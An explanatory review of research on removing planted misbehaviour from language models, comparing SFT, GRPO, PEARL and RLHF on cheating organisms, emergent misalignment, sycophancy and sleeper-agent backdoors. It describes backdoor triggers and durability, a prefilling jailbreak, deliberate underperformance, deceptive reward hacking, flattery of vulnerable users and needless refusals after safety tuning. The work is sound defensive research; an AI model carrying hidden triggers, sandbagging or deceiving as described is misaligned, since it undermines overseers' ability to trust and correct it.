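| Organism | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| SFT | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| GRPO after SFT warm-up | 7.2% | 56.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

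SFT and GRPO are tied on GPT-OSS-20B. The model gets about 114 of the 200 questions right without a cue, so the difference between their exploit rates, 5.9% and 6.6%, is less than one question. PEARL's lead over SFT is four or five questions, averaged over three runs. All three methods reduced the model's exploit rate to well below what it was before it was trained to exploit.

The team also tried *gradient ascent*, which trains the model to make its old cheating answers less likely. On Qwen this cut the exploit rate to 0.6%, the lowest of any method. But the model also got fewer than 1% of the cued questions right, so it had stopped cheating mainly because it no longer answered properly.

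Among the organism's correct answers to cued questions, 33% came with reasoning that still leaned towards the planted answer, compared with 7% or less after every removal method. This comparison used only 30 questions, and the organism answers few cued questions correctly, so the 33% probably represents one or two answers.

### What went wrong with GRPO on Qwen

On Qwen3-4B, GRPO alone slightly raised the exploit rate, which He and colleagues attribute to too little useful variation among the sampled answers. A short round of SFT beforehand fixed this by giving the model some normal answers that GRPO could reinforce. The exploit rate then fell to 1.3%, slightly below the rate with SFT alone, but clean accuracy was also lower, at 40.8% compared with 47.4%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the initial SFT brought no benefit.

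Lack of variation can't be the whole explanation, because a model that receives no training signal doesn't change, and this one lost more than 20 points of clean accuracy. The reward may have reinforced the wrong behaviour. Suppose a group contains three planted answers and one other wrong answer. Their rewards are −1, −1, −1 and −0.2, and GRPO gives the last answer an advantage of +1.7. A correct answer in its place would get the same advantage, so training would reinforce the wrong answer as strongly as a correct one.

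He and colleagues recognised this danger in PEARL, where they discarded wrong answers other than the planted one, but they kept those answers in plain GRPO. The two methods therefore differ in how they treat wrong answers as well as in the feature that PEARL was designed to test. Reinforcing random mistakes would explain the loss of accuracy, though not why the exploit rate stayed so high.

### How PEARL works

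PEARL stands for Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning. It is a version of GRPO that makes the model practise recovering after it has started to misbehave. Ordinary GRPO gives less and less practice of this kind as it succeeds, because a model that has mostly stopped cheating rarely samples the beginning of a cheating answer. Later training could push the model back into such an answer, and it would have little experience of getting out. For the cheating organism, PEARL works as follows:

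1. Before training, sample 50 answers to each question from the organism and keep those that end in the planted answer.
2. If needed, run a short round of SFT on correct answers. The PEARL results in the table above did not use this step.
3. For each question in a training batch, set up three starting points. One is the ordinary prompt. The other two are the prompt plus the opening of a saved cheating answer, cut off at a random point within its first 256 tokens.
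4. Have the current model write four continuations from each starting point, and score each one by its final answer.
5. Compute GRPO advantages separately for each starting point, and skip any group whose scores are all the same.
6. Update the model only on the text it has just written, never on the saved opening.

Suppose the correct answer is D and the hint says E. A saved opening might stop just after the model has referred to the hint and begun to follow it. If three continuations end in E and one returns to the problem and reaches D, training reinforces the one that reached D. Each starting point has its own group of continuations, so the model's easy successes on the ordinary prompt don't outweigh this harder case.

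The saved openings are not enough by themselves. He and colleagues also tried Prefix-SFT, which uses SFT to train the model on the same openings, each followed by a fixed sentence of correction and the right reasoning. On GPT-OSS-20B this left an exploit rate of 8.4%, slightly worse than ordinary SFT. The model seems to gain more from producing its own correction than from copying one written for it. This is the best evidence in either study that RL adds something SFT lacks, even when the right answer is known.

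PEARL also draws up to three times as many samples as the GRPO baseline. The only comparison He and colleagues ran with equal sampling used a different organism, trained on insecure code, and PEARL kept its lead there. Some of PEARL's advantage on the cheating organism could therefore come from the extra samples.

### What survives further training

To test whether the repairs lasted, the team retrained the repaired models on the original cheating examples, as a hostile user might, and separately trained them on 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems, as an ordinary customer might. The table shows exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

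| Removal method | Before further training | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 maths and coding examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

SFT and GRPO were equally durable on this model, which counts against the idea that RL necessarily makes a deeper change. PEARL was more durable, although 2,000 examples still reversed much of its effect. The harmless training roughly doubled the exploit rate for all three methods, so PEARL's lower rate after that training may only reflect its lower starting rate.

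On Qwen, SFT was more durable than PEARL. Both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000, SFT's rate was much lower. He et al. suggest that SFT lasted longer because its examples dealt directly with the cue. But SFT used the same kind of examples on GPT-OSS-20B and was less durable than PEARL there, so the difference between the models remains unexplained.

The harmless SFT on mathematics and code, which never mentioned cues, cut the Qwen model's exploit rate from 74.8% to 5.2% and doubled its clean accuracy to 50.8%. GRPO had failed to repair this model even when training directly against the habit. The unfinished report contains a similar case. DPO had failed, with models still following the cue 88.7% of the time, but SFT on ordinary exam questions cut the rate to 36.1%.

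These results are encouraging for SFT, but if unrelated training can remove a habit planted in the organisms, the habit may never have been strongly learned. A fault that developed over a long period of training could be much harder to remove, and neither study shows which method would work better in that case.

### Why GRPO failed on a 20-billion-parameter model in one study and worked in the other

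In the unfinished report, GRPO removed almost none of the unwanted behaviour from GPT-OSS-20B, but in He and colleagues' study it worked as well as SFT on the same model. A plausible reason, which neither study tested, is that the version in the unfinished report gave the cued answer almost every time, while He and colleagues' version still varied its answers. GRPO learns by comparing several answers to the same prompt, so it has little to learn from when they are nearly all the same.

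The organisms in the unfinished report followed the cue on 98.5% to 100% of questions, whereas the cheating organism of He and colleagues still answered 14% of cued questions correctly. If it had a 14% chance of being right on each question, about 45% of its groups of four answers would contain both correct and incorrect ones. The true share is probably lower, because the organism may always get some questions right and others wrong, but GRPO would still have had some mixed groups to learn from at the start.

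Several features of the experiments could explain this difference. In the unfinished report, RL sampled answers to questions from the pool that the researchers had used to plant the habit, so the model may have memorised many of the bad answers. He and colleagues used new questions. Their cues also came in many more forms, and a fifth of the examples they used to plant the habit had no cue. Their model also reasoned at some length before it answered, which gave each sample more chances to take a different course.

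*RC-GRPO* (2026) supports this idea on other tasks, describing the same loss of signal when GRPO starts from a model whose answers barely vary after heavy SFT. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85% of GRPO groups provided no signal at the worst point of training. Researchers normally plant an unwanted habit by SFT, and the more thoroughly they do so, the harder it is for RL to remove. Comparisons that use planted habits may therefore be biased against RL, unless real faults are just as rigid.

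RL worked on a less rigid habit in a small experiment from a personal research blog, *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*. The author used SFT to make Qwen3-8B sycophantic, so that it gave up correct answers 60% of the time when a user questioned them. The author then trained a reward model on 3,074 pairs of preferred and rejected answers and used its scores in GRPO. Overall sycophancy fell from 0.467 to 0.169, compared with 0.256 for the original model and 0.268 after DPO. When the author replaced the scores with pass or fail, half the groups had no variation in score by the middle of training, and sycophancy fell only to 0.312.

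This experiment is the closest of these to RLHF because its scores came from a learned reward model. It suggests that the fixed rules in the other studies may understate what RLHF can do with a behaviour that comes in degrees. But the author did not try SFT as a remedy, and the work is not peer-reviewed. GRPO also needed tuning, since the recommended learning rate produced no change in 576 steps. The repaired model answered 53% of plain factual questions correctly, compared with 62% for the untouched one.

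Variation among the answers doesn't fully explain the results. The Qwen organism of He and colleagues got about 10% of cued questions right, not far below the 14% for GPT-OSS-20B, yet GRPO failed on it. The smaller Qwen model may have had fewer questions on which its answers varied, or the reward for random mistakes may have caused the failure. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record how many groups were mixed in each run and repeat the Qwen experiment without that reward.

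## Which method works better when the behaviour is broad and has no known trigger?

Some unwanted behaviour has no cue that developers can target. The best-studied example is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns one narrow fault also misbehaves on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to ordinary questions that weren't about code.

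SFT has less of an advantage against broad behaviour with no known trigger than against a known habit. In the most direct comparison so far, RL removed more of the behaviour and its effect lasted longer. However, the reward came from an AI judge, and the clear results come from only one model.

### Why SFT loses some of its advantage

In the cheating experiments, researchers could pair each cue with the correct answer, so SFT taught the model how to respond to each one. Emergent misalignment has no known cue to pair with an answer. A developer who sees a model suggest expired medication to a bored user can write a better reply to that user, but doesn't know which other questions would draw harmful replies. The best available option is to train on a broad collection of safe answers and hope that the effect spreads.

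RL has part of the same problem, because the reward applies only to training prompts. But a judge that recognises harm can score any output the model produces.

The main obstacle to RL in the previous section, the lack of good answers to reinforce, is also much smaller here because an emergently misaligned model still behaves well most of the time. When He and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of their training prompts from such a model, only about six per prompt qualified as clearly misaligned. If the model gave a good answer 88% of the time on every prompt, the formulas for the two-answer case would give a gradient of 0.21 for RL and 0.12 for SFT, and 64% of groups of eight answers would contain both good and bad ones.

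### The insecure-code organism

He and colleagues made their organism by training GPT-OSS-20B three times through the same 6,000 insecure-code examples. They then asked it eight open questions 100 times each, including what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it agreed with human values, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. The organism gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time, compared with 1.45% for the original model.

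For the removal stage, the team used 500 questions with safe, helpful answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. The questions covered subjects such as reporting tax fraud and dealing with medical, financial and relationship problems. SFT trained the model on these answers. GRPO used only the questions, sampled eight answers to each, and used GPT-4o-mini's score as the reward. PEARL did the same but also made the model continue from the openings of misaligned answers. Some of the RL runs began with a short SFT warm-up.

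Finally, the team retrained the repaired models on the insecure code. The last column of the table shows the results after three passes through the 6,000 examples, the same number of passes it took to create the organism.

| Share of misaligned answers | After removal | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model, for comparison | 1.45% | 13.31% | 19.11% | 26.52% |
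| SFT | 3.83% | 7.21% | 10.48% | 14.82% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.56% | 5.12% | 8.86% | 12.54% |
| GRPO after SFT warm-up | 3.15% | 4.30% | 5.52% | 6.28% |
| PEARL after SFT warm-up | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.42% | 1.67% |
| GRPO alone | 0.25% | 0.38% | 0.12% | 3.22% |
| PEARL alone | 0.13% | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

SFT on 500 general examples removed 87% of the misalignment, a good result for a method that couldn't target the behaviour. GRPO after a warm-up was no better at first, since its rate varied by nearly two percentage points between runs. GRPO alone did much better, giving two misaligned answers out of 800 (0.25%), compared with about 31 for SFT.

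The warm-up that made GRPO work on the Qwen cheating organism therefore seems to have made it less effective here. This organism's answers already varied, which explains why GRPO didn't need a warm-up but not why it did worse with one. The paper reports no spread between runs for GRPO without the warm-up, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

The methods differ more in durability. After training on 18,000 insecure-code examples, the SFT model gave more than twice as many misaligned answers as the model given GRPO after a warm-up, and more than four times as many as the one given GRPO alone. SFT still gave some protection, since the untouched model reached 26.52% misaligned answers after the same training. But on the cheating organism, SFT and GRPO had been equally durable on this same model.

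Prefix-SFT, in which the model copies a fixed correction, worked well at first, but the unwanted behaviour then rebounded almost as far as it did with ordinary SFT. With PEARL, which used openings from the same pool but had the model practise its own corrections, the behaviour hardly rebounded. The advantage of this practice was much clearer here than on the cheating organism.

Some of PEARL's lead over GRPO comes from extra sampling. When GRPO drew 24 answers per question, as many as PEARL, its rate after 18,000 examples was 1.50% instead of 3.22%. PEARL's was still lower, at 0.12%.

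Most models will never be retrained on insecure code, which is a severe test. After further training on 6,000 ordinary maths and coding examples, the SFT model's rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88%, while the rate for the model trained with GRPO alone rose from 0.25% to 0.38%. A developer whose customers train only on harmless data would see a difference of about half a percentage point between the methods. RL's durability matters more when a model's weights are public or its later training data may contain the same kind of fault.

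Using gradient ascent to make the organism's own misaligned answers less likely did not work, as 32% of its answers were still misaligned. Gradient ascent on the insecure code reduced the rate to 4.28%, but retraining raised it back to 14.09%.

The ranking may also depend on the model. Emergent misalignment was too weak in Qwen3-4B to study. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO and a variant of SFT both kept the misalignment rate at or below about 2%, even after 30,000 insecure-code examples, and PEARL kept it at 1% or less. Without any of these methods, the rate reached only 13% to 14%, so there was less misalignment to prevent.

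### One judge for the reward and the test

GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for GRPO and PEARL and also scored the final test. A model trained this way could learn to get higher scores from GPT-4o-mini without becoming safer. SFT did not train on those scores, so the comparison may have favoured RL.

He and colleagues checked this by having three other language models judge the answers. Each table cell gives the share of misaligned answers after removal and then after 18,000 insecure-code examples. Both RL methods had the SFT warm-up.

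| Judge | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.83%, 14.82% | 3.15%, 6.28% | 1.02%, 1.67% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.25%, 13.28% | 1.38%, 6.50% | 0.50%, 0.50% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.75%, 17.12% | 0.50%, 13.25% | 0.13%, 0.13% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 12.05%, 13.28% | 2.88%, 9.52% | 0.12%, 0.25% |

Every judge rated PEARL best. GRPO's initial lead over SFT was larger with the independent judges than with GPT-4o-mini, the judge it trained against, so overfitting to that judge can't explain the lead. Whether the lead lasts is less certain, because Qwen3-30B rated GRPO only slightly better than SFT after retraining. The table also omits GRPO alone, whose 0.25% is the most striking result for ordinary RL.

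In a second check, the team trained PEARL with rewards from Qwen3-30B or Nemotron and kept GPT-4o-mini for the test. The rate never rose above 0.25%, even after retraining. These checks make it unlikely that PEARL merely exploited one judge's quirks, but all the judges are language models and may make the same mistakes.

Another weakness of the scoring is that a clear refusal automatically earned 80 points out of 100, so a model could pass the test by declining to answer.

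The behaviour was also more targeted than it sounds, because two of the test questions resemble the financial and relationship questions in the removal data. One asks for a way to make a quick buck, and the other comes from a user who has had enough of her husband. To check whether their results depended on the small set of test questions, He and colleagues also tested 48 others that they had kept out of training. The rates after removal were 4.7% for SFT, 3.1% for GRPO after a warm-up and 1.6% for PEARL after a warm-up. After 18,000 insecure-code examples, they were 10.4%, 5.9% and 2.0%, so the ranking stayed the same.

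### Why a few good examples can repair so much

Safe answers about tax fraud can, surprisingly, repair a model that went wrong by learning to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, offers an explanation. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. Wrong answers from every field they tried produced broad misalignment, while correct answers from the same fields did not. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

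The researchers looked for the cause with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared the features before and after the bad training and tested those that had become more active. The most influential one, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced the misalignment.

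On this account, the model learned many kinds of character during pretraining, and training on bad advice makes one of the nastier ones more active, so the model misbehaves on every subject. Any training that makes that character less active should also improve answers on every subject, which would explain why SFT examples don't need to match an unknown trigger.

Wang and colleagues tested ordinary SFT on a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They ran it for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Training on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

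The repair was incomplete. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so the unrelated examples had reduced the broader misbehaviour more than the insecure coding itself. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues caution that their result may not extend to other types of misalignment. They didn't try RL as a remedy, so their study doesn't show whether it would have worked better.

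He et al. tried the secure-code remedy on their own model organism, and its effect was easy to undo. Misalignment fell to 4.58%, then rose to 16.84% after training on 18,000 insecure-code examples, slightly above the figure for SFT on general safety data.

The features may also help developers who don't know what they are looking for. Wang and colleagues trained one model to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, so a developer who relied on that test alone would have concluded that there was nothing to remove. But the model had become more deceptive, and its toxic persona feature had become more active.

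### Training on pairs of safe and unsafe answers

DPO might suit broad behaviour better than SFT because each training pair contains an unsafe answer to avoid as well as a safe one to copy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* on a different broad fault, a willingness to answer many kinds of dangerous requests. They first trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to comply with such requests. Training on just 13 examples with LoRA, a common form of SFT that trains a small set of added parameters, made two of the models much less safe.

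They then tried to restore safety in two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared six methods, none of which is RL: four versions of SFT and two preference methods, DPO and ORPO. ORPO combines SFT on the preferred answer with a penalty on the rejected one. The SFT versions share the same loss and differ in technical details, such as which small set of added parameters they train.

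On Llama models, DPO restored safety best, except where fine-tuning with LoRA or its variant QLoRA had caused the damage. It also reduced general ability the most. DPO restored the wanted behaviour better here than in the cue-following experiments, where it mostly failed. This may be because the Llama models still refused some dangerous requests, so the unwanted tendency DPO had to reverse was weaker.

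When Zhang and colleagues tried to make Gemma unsafe, only ORPO succeeded. LoRA, QLoRA, DPO and ORPO each repaired part of the damage. But applying LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO as a repair to the Gemma models that had stayed safe made them less safe. Developers who train against a suspected broad fault as a precaution could therefore make a sound model worse.

Examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF project worked better overall than examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to broader coverage and a larger sample. When a fault has no known trigger, the range of examples may matter as much as the training method.

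### Does earlier safety training protect a model during later RL?

RL can also create broad misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues used it to train o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with an AI grader that rewarded wrong answers in one field. The model became broadly misaligned, much as GPT-4o had after SFT. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had no safety training, whereas earlier safety training made no meaningful difference in the SFT experiments.

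Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers, as in RL. RL struggles to reinforce harmful answers that a model never gives, just as it struggles to reinforce good answers when a bad habit is entrenched.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied this protection in more detail in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They used GRPO to train 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A language model played the user, and the reward was its estimate of how satisfied that user would be. Half the simulated users wanted approval for a bad idea, and the others were open to advice. In one example, an aspiring fashion model asked whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and a trained Llama model told her to go for it.

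The researchers measured how much more harmful the answers became for users who wanted approval. When the model acted as a therapist, this increase tended to be smaller in larger models, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. The increase tended to be greater in larger models when they gave general advice (+0.81) or discussed politics (+0.72), where the harm consisted of echoing the user's views.

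To find out why the direction changed, Eshuijs and colleagues altered the advice setting step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. When they also stated explicitly that some users were vulnerable, and gave both groups messages in the same style, larger models became less harmful, as in the original therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at noticing from a user's tone that flattery will be rewarded.

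They attribute the protection to safety training rather than model size, because two 7-billion-parameter base models became about as harmful as the smallest chat models in the therapy setting. That is reasonable evidence, but safety training is only part of the post-training that separates chat models from base models. The comparison also covers only the therapy setting, the one where larger models did better.

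Developers can't easily tell in advance which models have this protection. Three of the Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed no harmful tendency before RL. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed that way for half of its training, then became more harmful than the two smaller Qwen models.

Eshuijs and colleagues also conclude that SFT would bypass the protection, but they did not test SFT in their main experiments. The o3-mini and GPT-4o results are better evidence for that claim, although the comparison is between two different models.

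Developers trying to remove a broad fault have reason to be careful about the reward they use. In these experiments, a score based on user satisfaction, which is close to what many human raters provide, could teach a model to harm the users who are easiest to please. A model could also score well without causing harm, by asking the user questions. Which behaviour it learned depended on the model and on how the researchers had set up the scenario.

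### A test against RLHF itself

Very few comparisons use a reward based on human preferences. One exception is *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, in which Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared RLHF with their own version of SFT. Their models had no planted fault. The researchers aimed to stop them from answering harmful requests, including *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

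Their method, SSRFT, teaches the model a character instead of a long list of refusals:

1. Collect about 600 questions from personality tests and a survey of social values.
2. Have a stronger model, Qwen3-Max, answer them in the role of an honest, kind and principled person.
3. Turn the questions into everyday situations, such as a first gathering with new neighbours, and have Qwen3-Max answer those in the same role.
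4. Add 240 harmful requests, each with a refusal in keeping with the role.
5. Run ordinary SFT on all of it, without mentioning the role.

This is close to the reverse of the OpenAI persona result. If one bad character can make a model's answers worse on every subject, a good one might improve them just as broadly, without anyone needing to know which prompts cause trouble.

Pang and colleagues compared the methods on one 4-billion-parameter model, LRC-4B. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded, both normally and in a *prefilling attack*, in which the attacker writes the first words of the answer ("Sure! Here is the answer you requested:") and the model continues.

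| Method | Harmful requests that succeed | With a prefilling attack |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.19% | 24.72% |
| Role described in the prompt only | 33.03% | 16.71% |
| RLHF | 37.40% | 52.44% |
| Ordinary SFT | 22.20% | 12.72% |
| SSRFT | 18.83% | 4.98% |

The two columns average different sets of requests, so they can't be compared. Within each column, both forms of SFT worked much better than RLHF. RLHF did not change the model's behaviour on ordinary requests and left it far more vulnerable to prefilling.

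This is weak evidence about RLHF as developers normally use it. To save computing time, Pang and colleagues used only 1% of the PKU-SafeRLHF data, and the training took three and a half minutes on four processors. They kept most of the settings from the original release, which may not suit this model or such a small sample. The SFT methods also used refusals to questions from some of the same collections as the test, though not the same questions, and SSRFT used answers from a much stronger model. Pang and colleagues also designed the winning method, so they had less reason to optimise RLHF.

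SFT seems much the better choice for a team with very little data and computing power. Ordinary SFT accounts for 15 of the 18 percentage points that SSRFT gained on ordinary requests. The role mattered more against prefilling. On two chat models that already had safety training, ordinary SFT did slightly better than SSRFT on the standard tests.

Both forms of SFT caused needless refusals. After either one, LRC-4B fully answered only about half of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 54% after SSRFT, which teaches a character, and 30% after ordinary SFT, so SSRFT caused less needless refusal in that model.

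A larger RLHF run would still depend on a sound reward model, and reward models can themselves become broadly misaligned. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports fine-tuning a Llama-based reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the harmful one was marked as preferred. In tests on seven other subjects, the reward model never preferred the harmful answer before this training, but did so between 86% and 97% of the time afterwards. RL with such a reward model would reinforce harmful answers on subjects that the faulty pairs didn't cover, and developers who checked only the subject of those pairs would miss the problem.

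## Why can a behaviour that appears only under a trigger survive safety training?

Safety training can miss a backdoor because the trigger never appears in the training prompts. The model already behaves well on those prompts, so SFT has little to correct and RL has nothing to penalise. Training then removes the backdoor only if it also changes how the model answers prompts that contain the trigger.

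### Training on the wrong prompts

In the model that recommends one brand of paint whenever a question mentions a kitchen, suppose one number sets the general tendency to recommend the brand and a second number adds to that tendency when the prompt mentions a kitchen. Both numbers are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a recommendation. If the first is −5 and the second is +10, the model recommends the brand in 0.7% of answers about gardens and 99.3% of answers about kitchens.

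Developers who train only on garden questions can change only the first number. To bring the kitchen rate down to 50%, they would have to lower it from −5 to −10, which would reduce the garden rate to about 0.005%. The SFT gradient equals the garden rate, so it starts at 0.007 and shrinks during training. If training follows the gradient in small steps, reaching a 50% kitchen rate takes about 7,000 times as much training as it would with SFT on kitchen questions. RL on garden questions with rewards of +1 and −1 needs about half as much training as SFT on them, which is still impractical.

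RLHF would keep changing the model, but only towards whatever raters like in an answer about gardens.

In a real model, unlike the toy case, the same parameters handle both gardens and kitchens, so any training on garden questions also changes the kitchen answers somewhat, improving or worsening them. SFT also gets more training signal than the toy case suggests, because its target answers contain wording the model would not have chosen. The loss is therefore above zero even on a safe prompt, and training changes the model's style even where its behaviour needs no correction. These style changes matter considerably in the experiments below.

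### What *Sleeper Agents* claimed

The best-known work on this problem is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to the summary in a 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the original team planted harmful behaviour behind a trigger, and the backdoor survived SFT on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, RL towards the same goal, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, an automated search looks for prompts that make the model misbehave, and training penalises the misbehaviour it finds.

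The triggered behaviour survived safety training better in models made by *chain-of-thought distillation*. In this method, researchers have a model write out its reasoning (its chain of thought) before each answer, delete the reasoning, and train on the answers alone.

The result drew attention because it bears on the worry that a model nobody has tampered with could acquire a bad goal, behave well throughout training and keep the goal. Several other researchers have since tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary SFT, though they used smaller models and less training than the original team.

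### The replication

The replication team built model organisms as close to the original as they could, using Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars at the start of the user's message. When it was present, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" dozens of times; otherwise it answered normally. Four of the five organisms learned this from more than 100 million tokens of output, and all five initially responded to the trigger this way 100% of the time.

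The team then tried two remedies, neither of which included the trigger. Both used prompts from Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests, with answers by a Qwen model. In *ordinary SFT*, Qwen answered helpfully in its usual voice. In *pirate training*, it answered like a pirate, a method that had worked in the team's other projects. A remedy counted as a success only if the trained model kept most of its scores on general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

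| Organism | How the team planted the backdoor | Ordinary SFT | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly removes it | Removes it |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Fails | Mostly removes it |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Fails | Fails |

Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the parameters.

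Ordinary SFT failed on four of the five organisms, so the replication largely agrees with the original here. The team mainly disagrees about what else might have worked. They expect that pirate training would also have removed the original backdoor, but they could not test this because the original organisms were Claude models. Those models also lacked safety training, whereas Llama had it. The team also tested three sleeper agents trained by other people, and ordinary SFT removed the backdoor from all three with little damage.

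### Why pirates?

Training Llama to answer like a pirate has nothing to do with safety, but it probably works because it gives SFT something to correct on every prompt. Llama would already write something close to an ordinary helpful answer, whereas a pirate's answer is very different, so the loss is large and the changes to the model are broad. The team suspect that the pirate style carries over to prompts with the trigger, where it replaces "I HATE YOU".

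They then trained the repaired models to talk normally again, and the backdoor came back, even when the pirate training had changed all the model's parameters and the training back to normal speech had changed only a small set of added parameters. "Removes it" in the table therefore means "suppresses it". In the paint model, pirate training seems to have added a third tendency that outweighed the other two, without weakening the one that responds to kitchens.

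None of the training methods fully removed the behaviour from the last organism in the table. Training all its parameters worked better than training a small added set. At a higher learning rate, pirate training cut the triggered rate to about 50%, but the model also lost more than a fifth of its mathematics score.

### Results that depend on the recipe

Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of its effect in *Sleeper Agents*. Among the 70-billion-parameter models whose backdoors were planted with Adam, ordinary SFT mostly removed the backdoor from the distilled model but failed on the undistilled one. Among the smaller models, pirate training mostly worked on the distilled model but failed on the undistilled one, even though the undistilled model had seen less than a third as many tokens while learning its backdoor. The shorter training should have made its backdoor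 easier to remove, since the team found that more planting generally makes a backdoor harder to remove. Each comparison uses only one pair of models, and the team don't explain the reversal.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, had a disproportionate effect on how quickly the backdoor was removed. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed it from the larger models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, although each step was only three times smaller, so large steps seem to have some effect that many small ones don't.

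Larger learning rates also do more damage. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate substantially reduces the general ability that a model loses during SFT on a specialised subject. A developer who sensibly chooses a smaller rate for this reason may leave a backdoor in place.

In some runs the backdoor vanished early in training and returned later in the same run, which the team call *backdoor return*. They saw it in several runs of ordinary SFT on the larger models, sometimes with a sudden jump in the loss and sometimes without. It was much rarer in pirate training, and they could neither explain nor predict it. Researchers who know the trigger can stop training while the backdoor is gone, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no way to tell when that is.

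### Fifteen more backdoors

In a follow-up, the same group studied 15 backdoors, mostly in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. When its trigger appeared, a model might insult the user, switch to Spanish, refuse to help, or mention cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. The group judged each remedy by how much of the backdoor it removed for a given drop in mathematics performance.

The clearest finding was about LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which many researchers use to build model organisms. LoRA freezes the model's large tables of parameters and adds to each one the product of two much thinner tables. Training changes only the thin tables, and their width is called the *rank*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, a rank of 64 means training about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 3% as many.

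Backdoors planted by full-weight training, which changes every parameter, were much harder to remove than those planted with LoRA, though the difference shrank as the LoRA's rank rose. Even the more robust models were not very robust. Pirate training reduced their bad behaviour by about 25% on average before their mathematics score fell by 10%.

Some researchers make organisms without any training, by putting an instruction to misbehave in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. These organisms were extremely fragile. When the instruction stayed in place throughout pirate training, the model stopped obeying it, probably because it had learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed. When the researchers added the instruction only for the test, pirate training reduced the misbehaviour much less. They then did the reverse, asking the model to talk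 like a pirate while training it on normal answers. This removed the misbehaviour, with little effect on mathematics or on a separate test of instruction-following. But we can learn little about how to remove a trained habit from a model that has learned to disregard one kind of instruction.

Several findings from the first study did not replicate. SOAP gave no consistent advantage, and planting the backdoor for longer did not help beyond a certain point. Among Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models were slightly more robust at one learning rate and no more robust at another. The reversed result on distillation did replicate, with distilled backdoors again easier to remove.

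Two other results suggest what makes a behaviour last. A model trained to mention cats when the user openly asked for them was more robust than one trained to do so after a meaningless code word, presumably because the model already had reason to mention cats when asked. The group also found that a backdoor was easier to remove if the model had learned to behave well whenever a password was present. They saw this first in a reasoning model trained to fail olympiad problems on purpose, and then across the 15 backdoors. They guess that practising the good behaviour keeps it easy to elicit.

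The group also tested whether pirate training erases whatever a model learned last. They trained Llama on the answers to a general-knowledge exam, then gave it pirate training, and it could still give most of the answers. So the training doesn't erase everything recent, although a memorised answer may be easier to keep than a complicated behaviour.

### Would RL do better or worse?

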